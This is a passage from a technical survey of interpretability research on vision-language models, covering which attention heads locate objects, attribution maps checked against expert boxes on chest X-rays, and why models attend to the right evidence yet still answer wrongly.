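Localization heads are rare and sinks are common, so averaging over all heads can hide the object, as in the example of the 32 heads and the shoe. But *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which the averaged map falls on the right object. That paper used other models and focused on attention while the model outputs box coordinates in its answer, whereas the localization study measured attention at the end of the phrase. More heads may attend to the object when the model has to output the object's location.

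The choice of token matters in captions too. Wahba and colleagues, who select heads by their estimated effect on a word, found that the map for "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse. A researcher who reads attention only at the noun would miss this. On one set of photographs, their maps for object words overlapped the named objects better than those of six other methods in all six models, by 1.1 to 10.3 points. Their method did not score highest on the share of the map that falls inside the object's outline. Its maps covered more of the object but also extended past its edges.

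### Heads that the answer depends on

Park and colleagues looked for heads whose removal stops a model from finding an object. They gave each head a score equal to its attention inside the annotated box, averaged over examples and over the tokens of the answer:

$$s^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e}\sum_{i \in B_e} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

Here $E$ is the set of examples, $T_e$ the tokens of the model's answer to example $e$, and $B_e$ the image tokens that overlap the annotated box. The paper calls the 20 top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. They make up 1.7 to 2.6% of all heads. Five to ten annotated examples identify nearly the same heads as 200 examples do.

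The selected heads agree with the boxes by construction, so masking them is more informative. On RefCOCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 7.5% of objects with these 20 heads masked, compared with 86.0% with 20 random heads masked. With the selected heads masked, it still wrote well-formed boxes, but usually in the wrong places. Accuracy collapsed similarly in all eleven VLMs the researchers tested. The heads also mattered for questions that did not ask for a box, as these accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B show.

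| Benchmark | All heads (%) | 20 random heads masked (%) | 20 retrieval heads masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (attributes such as colour) | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial457 (spatial reasoning) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Other specialised heads are a more informative control than random heads, because most heads attend little to the image. Masking localization heads lowered accuracy on RefCOCO less than masking retrieval heads did. Heads chosen for their attention while the model processes the phrase also mattered less than heads chosen for their attention while it generates the answer. The heads that show the object most clearly are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the model's accuracy.

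Retrieval heads seem to belong to the language model rather than the image encoder. Masking the positions of Magma-8B's retrieval heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which has a different encoder but the same underlying language model, reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. Heads found on short inputs can also matter on much longer ones. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tests whether models can find an item in a long document of text and pictures. It reports that masking heads found in documents of about 8,000 tokens reduced image retrieval to 0% in documents of more than 100,000 tokens.

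Masking shows that a model needs certain heads. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, asked whether pointing a head elsewhere changes what the model describes. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. Their gaze score is the average attention that a head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$:

$$G^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{(\ell,h)}_{k,k}$$

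where $A_{k,j}$ is the total weight on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. They kept the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152. When the model described a whole strip unprompted by panel, the attention of these heads moved from one panel to the next in step with the text.

The researchers then forced the 100 heads to put all their image attention on a chosen panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The answer matched that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Making the same change to random heads gave 14.6%, and changing all heads gave 0.9% because the model produced gibberish. The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When the heads were directed to the box around an object, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when other heads were directed there. The method worked less well for small objects (61.7%),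 which cover few image tokens.

This is direct evidence that a model's answer can depend on where certain heads attend, but the result does not hold for every model. Redirecting the best set of heads succeeded in only 39.0% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Yet LLaVA-1.5-13B had the most accurate localization heads of the ten models in the earlier study. An object's location can therefore be easy to read from a model's heads even when redirecting their attention gives little control over the answer. Gandikota and Bau suspect, but have not tested in a controlled comparison, that gaze heads form only if developers train the image encoder together with the language model, which the makers of LLaVA and Bunny did not do.

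### Different heads, different jobs

Gaze heads and localization heads are mostly different. Gandikota and Bau ranked all heads by gaze score, by the localization criteria, and by the amount of attention to the image. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three rankings.

Gaze heads also carry out only part of the process of answering. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* divides that process into steps and looks for the heads responsible for each. Of the 32 heads it finds for reading a panel's contents, 23 are among the 100 published gaze heads, but few of the heads for the other steps are. A map from gaze heads may therefore show where the model reads without showing how it selected that location.

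A head can also attend to the right place without passing on what is there. For tasks in which a model must retrieve one image, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* ranks heads separately by how strongly they attend to the target image and by how much recoverable information about it they write into the model's running state. In four models, only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

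Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, likewise found that how much a head contributes to the answer need not match how much attention it gives to the image. They asked models to name the main object in a photograph, then disabled one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated. They therefore disabled many random groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to estimate what each head adds. The regression explained at least 77% of the variance in every model. Ranking heads by these estimates also accounted for the answer with fewer heads than ranking them by attention did.

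This may explain a result that seems to contradict the masking experiments. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) took a VLM and removed the heads that contributed most to its visual attention. A second model judged 83% of the captions accurate before any heads were removed and 66% with 20 removed. But accuracy on questions rose from 68% to 72% with five or ten heads removed and returned to 68% with 20. The study concludes that removing such heads makes answers less accurate, but its results support this only for captions. The answers to the questions may have depended on other heads.

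Despite these differences, the studies broadly agree that the relevant heads are in the middle or later layers, where Kim and colleagues found the most important ones. The best localization heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B are near the middle of the decoder, and the gaze heads of Qwen3-VL-8B are concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

### Regions that the model demonstrably used

Comparing attention maps with annotated boxes is a fundamentally flawed test of whether the maps are faithful, because a model may rely on evidence outside the boxes. Suppose a model correctly says that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, but only because it detected a pacemaker near the collarbone. A faithful map would mark the pacemaker and miss the radiologist's box around the heart. A map that marked the heart on every X-ray would score well without showing what the model used.

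In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong and colleagues fix this problem by first checking that the model used the box. They took X-rays on which experts had boxed abnormal findings and asked six VLMs whether there was evidence of each finding. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image-editing model painted over the finding inside the box, and kept its answer when the editing model altered everything outside the box. In the pacemaker example, editing the heart would not change the answer, so the case would be excluded.

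The researchers put 6,170 questions to each of the six models. When the models answered directly, only about 5% of the resulting cases passed all three tests. Gemma3-4B's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it used the evidence. On questions from the ImaGenome dataset, it was right 92% of the time when it reasoned step by step, but only 4.6% of its answers passed all three tests. Every question asked about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to say "yes" would be right without using the X-ray. Medical training helped, with MedGemma-4B passing on 19.9% of the ImaGenome questions when answering directly, compared with 3.0% for Gemma3-4B.

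Xiong and colleagues then turned each attribution method's maps into boxes and compared them with the experts' boxes on the remaining cases. The table gives the IoU in per cent for several methods, averaged over the six models. The attention head is the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
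| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Apart from MedFocus, the researchers' own method, gradient-weighted attention scored best on two of the three datasets, ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. Its boxes contained nearly all of the annotated area, but 61% of the area they covered on ImaGenome, and 92% on VinDR-CXR, lay outside the annotations. It probably marked nearly the whole X-ray. The other methods scored lower than this largely uninformative map on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, even though the models had demonstrably used the annotated regions.

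Part of the failure comes from how the maps were turned into boxes. The researchers kept only the top tenth of each map's non-zero values, which penalizes a method when the annotated region is large. Choosing the best cut-off for each method and model raised the average IoU of the attention head from 14.0 to 25.3 and that of occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8. Both scores are still no higher than that of gradient-weighted attention, which averages about 26 over all cases.

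MedFocus divides the X-ray into named parts, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart. It blacks out one part or pair of parts at a time and selects whichever lowers the probability of the model's answer most. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22 with the selection blacked out, compared with 0.57 with a region of the same size elsewhere blacked out. The method therefore finds regions that affect the model's answer. However, its lead in the table is partly due to its list of parts, which comes from ImaGenome, the dataset where its advantage is largest. On VinDR-CXR, it is barely ahead of occlusion.

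The three tests show that the model needed the boxed region, but not that it used nothing else. A map could therefore lose points for marking real evidence outside the box. The tests may also exclude findings that depend on proportions, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. Because the researchers discarded every wrong answer, their benchmark cannot show where a model's evidence lies when it makes a mistake.

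## Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

A benchmark containing only correct answers cannot show why models get other answers wrong. Two studies examined wrong answers and found that attention still tends to be stronger on the evidence, but they explain the errors differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models find the evidence but cannot make out its details, while Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, conclude that they often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

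### Enlarging the evidence

Zhang and colleagues used 4,370 TextVQA questions whose answer appears in only one place in the photograph. They computed the attention ratio, which compares attention to the answer's box with attention to other boxes of the same size, and averaged it separately for right and wrong answers. In BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the average was clearly above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

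The average ratio shows that failing to locate the evidence cannot explain all the errors, but not how many it does explain. If half the wrong answers had a ratio of 7 and the other half a ratio of 1, the average would be 4, even though the model showed no preference for the evidence in half of its mistakes.

The researchers then sorted the questions by how much of the photograph the answer covers. They called an answer small if it covers less than 0.5% and large if it covers at least 5%. Most models did worse the smaller the answer was. To test whether size was the cause, the researchers cropped the smallest square around the answer's box, enlarged it to the model's input size and gave the model both the crop and the original photograph. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the crop.

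| Model | Small answers | Medium answers | Large answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Lost detail may explain the low scores on small answers. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks each photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and represents it with 576 tokens, so a small answer covers the area of fewer than three tokens. A word of that size may be illegible before the decoder computes any attention. In one of the paper's examples, BLIP-2 gave the type of a distant bird as "white", then changed its answer to "egret" as the researchers cropped the image closer to the bird.

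However, the crop also shows the model where to look. A model that had failed to find a shop sign would also do better with a close-up of it, so the gains in the table could come from either source. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used the model's own relative attention to choose the crop. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2% on the full set of TextVQA questions. Crops chosen by three external vision tools raised it to 49.4% at most, so an extra picture does not help much unless it shows the right place.

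Cropping to the annotated boxes raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from about 47% to 64%, averaged over the three size groups. The model's own crops gave less than half that gain. Some of the shortfall comes from weaker enlargement. The model's crops were at least 336 pixels on each side, in photographs that average 954 by 818 pixels, so they were usually much wider than a small piece of text. The rest may come from questions where the model's attention missed the answer.

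Results on V\*, a benchmark of small objects in large scenes, also suggest that models sometimes miss the evidence. Attention-based cropping raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 47.6% when the researchers computed attention over the whole image at once, and to 62.3% when they split the image into blocks and computed attention for each block separately. Shrinking a very large scene seems to remove the information needed to locate the object as well as the information needed to describe it.

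If lost detail is the problem, models that accept larger images should gain less from cropping. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 with higher input resolution, did gain less, rising from 65.2% to 68.7% on TextVQA. *AnswerMap* also found only a small gain from cropping with a newer model.

Answer size explains only part of the results in the table. With the crop, LLaVA-1.5 read small answers better than large ones, so the groups must also differ in some other way, perhaps in how hard the questions are. On large answers, 43% of its responses were still wrong after the crop, even though the text was easy to find and reasonably large. Ambiguous questions or strict scoring may explain some of these errors, since GPT-4o also got 28% wrong, but the rest need a different explanation.

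### Highlighting the evidence

Liu and colleagues studied how attention changes from layer to layer to look for an explanation of why models attend to the right place but answer wrongly. They used questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics, with evidence boxes from Visual CoT. For each layer of six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, they compared the average attention on tokens inside and outside the box. In the early layers, most attention went to the question. In deeper layers, tokens inside the box received more attention on average than those outside, whether the answer was right or wrong.

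The paper shows that a model can attend to the evidence and still refuse to answer when the answer is visible, give only part of the answer, or invent something. In one invented answer, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver". The researchers suggest that the two terms often occur together in training text, and that this association outweighed what the image showed.

A better baseline would make the comparison between right and wrong answers more convincing. In these datasets the evidence is nearly always text, while much of the area outside the box is blank paper or background. A model that attended to text regardless of the question would therefore also attend more to the evidence than to the rest of the page. Measuring attention to the same box when the model is asked a different question about the same page would rule this out. The relative attention used by Zhang and colleagues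 partly rules it out, because it divides by attention under a generic prompt.

To choose layers, Liu and colleagues computed each layer's AUC against the evidence boxes on about 100 TextVQA questions and kept the top 10%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. Zhang and colleagues also took their crops from layer 14 in this model, and the two best localization heads in a study of individual heads are in the same layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, all seven selected layers are between 49 and 56 of 64, and in Gemma 3 27B they are scattered between 35 and 58 of 62.

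Layers chosen for their agreement with the boxes are guaranteed to score well on the questions used to choose them. The agreement carried over to other kinds of image but was weaker. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the resulting maps had an AUC of 0.85 on documents, 0.79 on receipts and 0.78 on infographics.

The researchers then used these maps to change the picture. They averaged attention over the chosen layers, replaced isolated spikes with the average of their neighbours, and blurred the result into a smooth mask $\tilde e$ with values between 0 and 1. They multiplied the brightness of each pixel $I_{ij}$ by a factor that depends on the mask:

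$$\hat I_{ij} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e_{ij}\big)\, I_{ij}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The highlight halves the brightness of pixels with a mask value of 0 and leaves those with a value of 1 unchanged. Unlike a crop, it does not enlarge the evidence, so a word still occupies the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four datasets.

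| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Same model |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Same model |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Same model |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
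| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

Every model improved, by 5.7 points on average. However, half of them used maps from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, because extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, therefore shows that this model does better when another model marks the evidence, not that it had already located the evidence itself. The four models that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall result does not depend on using another model's maps.

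The change in the prompt is a more serious problem. With the highlighted image, the researchers also told the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. When the answer is text in the image, this instruction could increase exact matches even without a highlight. A prompt that asked the model to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but it did not include the instruction to use only words from the picture.

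The researchers also didn't test a highlight on a random region, which would show how much of the gain depends on the highlight's location. The highlight may only need to be in roughly the right place, because they blurred the mask over up to half the image's shorter side. Performance was 5.1 points lower without the blur, which they attribute to the mosaic-like patterns that an unblurred mask leaves on the image.

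### Lost or unused

The two diagnoses differ on whether the tokens at the right place, once the model has attended to them, contain the information needed to answer. When a model answers "ama" for "moma", lost detail would mean that the tokens over the sign do not contain enough information to distinguish the two words, while unused evidence would mean that they do, but something else determines the answer.

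Attention weights cannot show whether a model perceived what it attended to, because they do not reflect the value vectors, which carry the content. A key might encode "writing on a building" and match a question about the sign, even if the value vector contains only a blur of letters. High attention on the sign therefore shows that the model located it, but not that it perceived the word. Liu and colleagues say the models perceived the evidence, but the attention they measured is equally consistent with the detail having been lost.

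Three tests could help to separate the explanations. The table gives the result each explanation would lead us to expect in its pure form.

| Test on wrongly answered questions | If detail is lost | If evidence goes unused |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the evidence without marking it | Large gain | Little gain |
| Mark the evidence without enlarging it | Little gain | Large gain |
| Train a separate classifier to read the content from the evidence tokens | The classifier fails | The classifier succeeds |

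The cropping study resembles the first test. LLaVA-1.5 gained 31 points on small text and 6 on large text, which is consistent with the model losing fine detail. The highlighting study resembles the second test, and its smaller but widespread gains are consistent with the model failing to use evidence it had perceived. Neither study fully separates these explanations, because cropping marks the evidence as well as enlarging it, and highlighting may also help the model perceive the evidence. Patches exchange information inside the image encoder, so darkening the area around a word leaves less information from that area to mix into the word's tokens.

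The studies also used mostly different models and questions, so both could be right about the errors they examined. Applying enlargement and highlighting separately to the same mistakes could show whether they correct the same ones. If highlighting corrected mistakes on large, legible text and enlargement corrected those on small text, the two diagnoses would apply to different errors.

The classifier test comes closest to answering the question, but a classifier may find a pattern in the tokens that the decoder never learned to use. Its success would show that the information was still present in the tokens, but not whether the decoder could have used it.

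### A fourth stripe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created pictures that contradict what models have learned. They added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth leg to mammals. They also changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, removed or replaced chess pieces, and added or removed rows on game boards. Then they asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

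The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures but did much worse on the altered ones.

| Task | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1 |
| Logos on shoes and cars | 6.1 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 |
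| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 |

Average accuracy over the seven tasks is 17.05%, and 75.7% of all answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted a model would say if it relied on memory or the surrounding pattern. The average somewhat overstates how well the models did. The optical illusion task uses yes/no questions, half of them about original illusions, so guessing alone would give about 50%. Without that task, the average falls to 11.4%.

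Lost detail is a weaker explanation here than for small text. The researchers presented every picture at three sizes (384, 768 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side) and found that size made little difference. Size may still matter for some objects, since accuracy was 17.6% for logos on shoes but only 0.4% for logos on cars, where the emblem is often tiny.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of VLM image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. This is the third test from the table above, and its result favours the unused-evidence explanation, because the encoders' output contained information about the extra leg but the models reported the usual number. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not use it on the five closed models in the main test. It might also have picked up traces that the editing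 software left around the added leg.

Vo and colleagues report that models still make these errors when they attend to the altered part. This result must also come from models with accessible weights. Asking models to locate the parts before counting them did not help significantly either.

The context had a larger effect. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reduced the share of predicted answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Writing the subject's name in the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognising a familiar subject triggers the familiar answer. However, removing the background also simplifies the picture, which may have made the parts easier to perceive.

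Poor image detail and memory can also combine to cause an error. In the *ResVision* example, three stripes is the answer one would expect from memory, yet enlarging the photograph alone corrected it. Memory may fill in whatever the image leaves uncertain. For the five-legged animals, the expectation from memory seems to override even a clear picture.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the written reasoning got longer, then declined. Given tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini used them on only about 30% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. GPT-5 and Grok 4, the newest models in the study, made similar errors. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which were trained specifically to count, did better, averaging 36.0%.

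### Right answers from the wrong region

If a model can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly, it might also answer correctly while attending elsewhere. Xing and colleagues looked for all four combinations of right and wrong answers with plausible and implausible regions. They made their maps by masking the image rather than from attention weights, so the maps are closer to a measure of how much the answer depends on each region.

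The researchers randomly selected 100 questions and judged by eye whether the region behind each answer matched human intuition. The three models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision (which processes images at several resolutions) and Cambrian (which combines several image encoders). The table gives a typical case for each combination.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible region** | Questions about the scene as a whole, for all three models | Many questions about spatial relations or requiring reasoning |
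| **Implausible region** | Counting questions answered by Cambrian | LLaVA-OneVision calls a flower yellow because its map falls on the centre instead of the petals |

A map can explain an error like the flower, because it shows that the model described the wrong part. Errors with a plausible region are harder to explain. The map shows that the answer depended on the right objects, but not whether the model misjudged their positions, lacked a fact or misread the question. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible regions than LLaVA-1.5 on most types of question, but this did not always make it more accurate.

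Right answers with an implausible region still depended on the image, because Xing and colleagues had first removed the questions that models could answer without relying much on it. Models do sometimes guess from the question. On MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that one widely used encoder confuses, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the researchers blurred the whole image. For the answers that remained, the model may have used evidence that the judges did not expect, or a shortcut that would fail on other images. The search may also have settled on a poor mask.

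The 100 examples are split among five types of question, so the percentages for each type are too uncertain to compare models closely. A separate statistical test suggests that the image encoder affects where the maps fall (p = 0.0008), while the size of the language model has no clear effect (p = 0.121). LLaVA-OneVision's maps looked similar with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

### Focus and correctness over thousands of answers

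Individual cases of all four kinds don't show whether attention predicts correctness on average. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They pooled 3,090 items: 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counts or spatial relations. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main results from essentially the same project.

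The researchers measured how focused attention was in two ways. The first was entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few patches. The second was the number of separate clusters, beyond the first, among the patches that make up the top 30% of attention. A value of 0 means that these patches form one connected area.

Neither measure predicted whether the answer was right. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of extra clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even at the value farthest from zero in these intervals, focus would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

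Masking the most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, which suggests that the models did use what they attended to. But the researchers do not report the effect of masking random patches, so part of the loss may come from damage to the image.

### Focused on what?

Both measures describe the shape of the attention map without using the location of the evidence. A map concentrated on an empty corner therefore counts as focused, while a map that correctly covers five scattered objects does not. The near-zero correlations show that a sharp map is not a sign of a correct answer, but they do not show whether attention on annotated evidence predicts correctness.

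In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows three baseball players and LLaVA-1.5's attention forms three separate clusters, but the model answers "four" with 92% confidence. Three clusters are desirable for this counting task, but the cluster measure treats this map as less focused than one that covers a single player.

In another example, PaliGemma is asked whether a dog is wearing a collar. Its attention concentrates on the dog, yet it answers "no", though a red collar is clearly visible. Mann and colleagues present this as excellent attention with a wrong answer. But the question is about the collar, and a map can focus sharply on a dog while giving little weight to its neck.

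Combining different kinds of question can also hide a relationship between focused attention and correct answers. In a set of 100 errors LLaVA-1.5 made on questions about objects, its attention was tightly focused on the relevant object about 15% of the time. Its attention was scattered for about 22% of its correct answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining. Scattered attention may be appropriate for a question about the weather but a warning sign when the question is about a small object. These two effects could cancel out in a pooled correlation, even if focus were informative within each type of question.

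Studies that did measure location found a weak or inconsistent relationship between where a model attends and whether it answers correctly. In the older VQA network that attended to a grid, attention to the relevant objects predicted correctness poorly. Zhang and colleagues found similar average attention ratios for right and wrong answers, which also suggests that location is a poor predictor. To test this directly on current models, researchers could compute the attention on annotated evidence for each question, then check how well it predicts correctness among questions of the same type with evidence of similar size.

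### More information in the hidden states

Mann and colleagues also asked whether a trained classifier could find a signal that their two measures had missed. They report each method's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on the 1,000 questions about whether an object is present.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of attention clusters | 0.501 |
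| Entropy of attention | 0.504 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 |
| Hidden state of the last layer, linear classifier | 0.620 |
| Attention maps of all 32 layers, neural network | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person could not easily see it in a heat map. The neural network's input showed where attention fell in every layer but not where the object was. The network learned from at most 800 questions, with 18,432 input values each, so a larger training set might have raised its score.

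A single hidden state did much better, but only when it came from the right layer. The researchers chose that layer using separate validation questions, which guards against picking one that did well by luck. With yes/no questions, part of the score may come from identifying which answer the model is about to give, because errors can be much more common for one answer than the other.

The advantage was smaller for other models and questions. The best hidden state reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but 0.738 for PaliGemma. On two broader sets of questions, VQAv2 and TextVQA, hidden states predicted correctness better than the model's own confidence in only three of six comparisons. Agreement among ten sampled answers predicted correctness more consistently across the three models, at 0.78 to 0.81 on the object questions, but it requires ten times as much computation.

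To see when the correct answer emerges inside the model, the researchers also applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers and compared the correct answer's score with that of its strongest competitor. In the example with the dog, the score for "yes" rose relative to the competing answer through the first ten layers of PaliGemma, but this gain was lost by layer 14. In LLaVA-1.5, the difference between right and wrong answers began to grow around layer 21 and was largest at layer 24.

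In LLaVA-1.5, this is after layers 14 to 19, where Liu and colleagues found the closest agreement between attention and evidence boxes. Much of the work of choosing an answer may thus happen after the model has located the evidence. Across all three models, the feed-forward layers produced 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead. These layers process each token separately after attention has combined information from several, and an attention map does not show this processing. The timing does not show whether the evidence was lost or unused, since blurred details collected at layer 14 would also lead to a wrong answer at layer 24.

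All of these measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024 with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues note that attention might be more closely linked to correctness in larger models, but they could not test closed models because the method needs access to a model's internal states.

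## Attention against the region the model itself cites

Gaze and annotated boxes both come from people. A researcher can also ask the model where something is and compare its reply with its attention map, for wrong answers as well as right ones. This requires a model that can express locations in text.

### A location written as text

Some models have special tokens for coordinates. *GAVEL* (2026) adds 1,025 of them to a model's vocabulary, numbered from −512 to 512. A position $v$ on an axis of $S$ pixels becomes the token with number

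$$q(v,S) = \operatorname{round}\left(512\cdot\frac{v - S/2}{S/2}\right)$$

The shoe photograph is 1,152 pixels wide, so if the edge of the left shoe were at pixel 720, its token would be 128. Other models write coordinates in ordinary digits. Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, on which the same edge would be at 625.

Either way, ordinary next-token training rewards only the exact token and gives no credit for a close number. A single wrong digit, such as 525 instead of 625, moves the edge by 115 pixels, nearly twice the width of the shoe. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason a model's box can be wrong while its attention is on the right object.

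Models may also favour certain coordinates whatever the image shows. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (2025) reports that when researchers shuffled the signals that encode each image token's position, the model still wrote similar coordinates from one run to the next, rather than scattered ones. A cited region can therefore partly reflect the model's default coordinates, much as human gaze partly reflects a bias towards the centre of the image.

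The order of the output matters too, because a box that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. *SATORI-R1* (2025) has a model write a caption, then boxes, then the answer, so the answer can draw on the boxes. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) shows that a box can be accurate without having played any part in the answer. Two VLMs judge several times whether an image supports a statement, and a small classifier picks the final label from the pattern of their judgements. Software then extracts a phrase from one of the VLMs' written justifications, and a separate detector draws a box around whatever the phrase names. The top box matched human annotations with a recall of 0.837, but the classifier received neither the justification nor the box.

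### Scoring maps at the model's own point

*AnswerMap* contains the most detailed comparison. Qwen3-VL-4B received 800 object descriptions from RefCOCOg, a referring-expression dataset, and wrote the centre point of each object. The researchers scored several maps at that point by AUC (chance is 0.5) and NSS (chance is 0).

The researchers' own map does not use attention. They cut the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, show the model one strip at a time, and ask whether the described object is present in it. They record the probability of "yes" as against "no". The value of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is

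$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 for the row and 0.8 for the column, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. A variant multiplies a 3-by-3 map by a 5-by-5 map, which also takes 16 runs and shows the model wider strips with more context. The method works best when only one object fits the description. With two, the map also gives high scores to the empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

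The last column of the table gives the correlation between the position of each map's weighted centre and the position of the model's point.

| Map | AUC | NSS | Correlation of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 1.36 | 0.665 |
| Strip map, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 | 0.853 | 1.56 | 0.711 |
| Gradient relevancy | 0.656 | 0.33 | 0.706 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 1.04 | 0.504 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | −0.22 | 0.224 |
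| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | −0.15 | −0.036 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | −0.16 | 0.120 |
| Random map | 0.486 | −0.05 | 0.048 |

The strip maps' agreement with the model's point comes from the image. When the researchers took the strips from a different photograph, the AUC fell to 0.475, and blank strips gave exactly 0.5. But the size of the strip maps' lead depends on the metric, because the weighted centre of the gradient relevancy map follows the model's point about as closely as they do. The strip questions and the pointing prompt are also nearly the same request, so the comparison partly tests whether the model's replies are consistent with each other.

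### Why attention scored below chance

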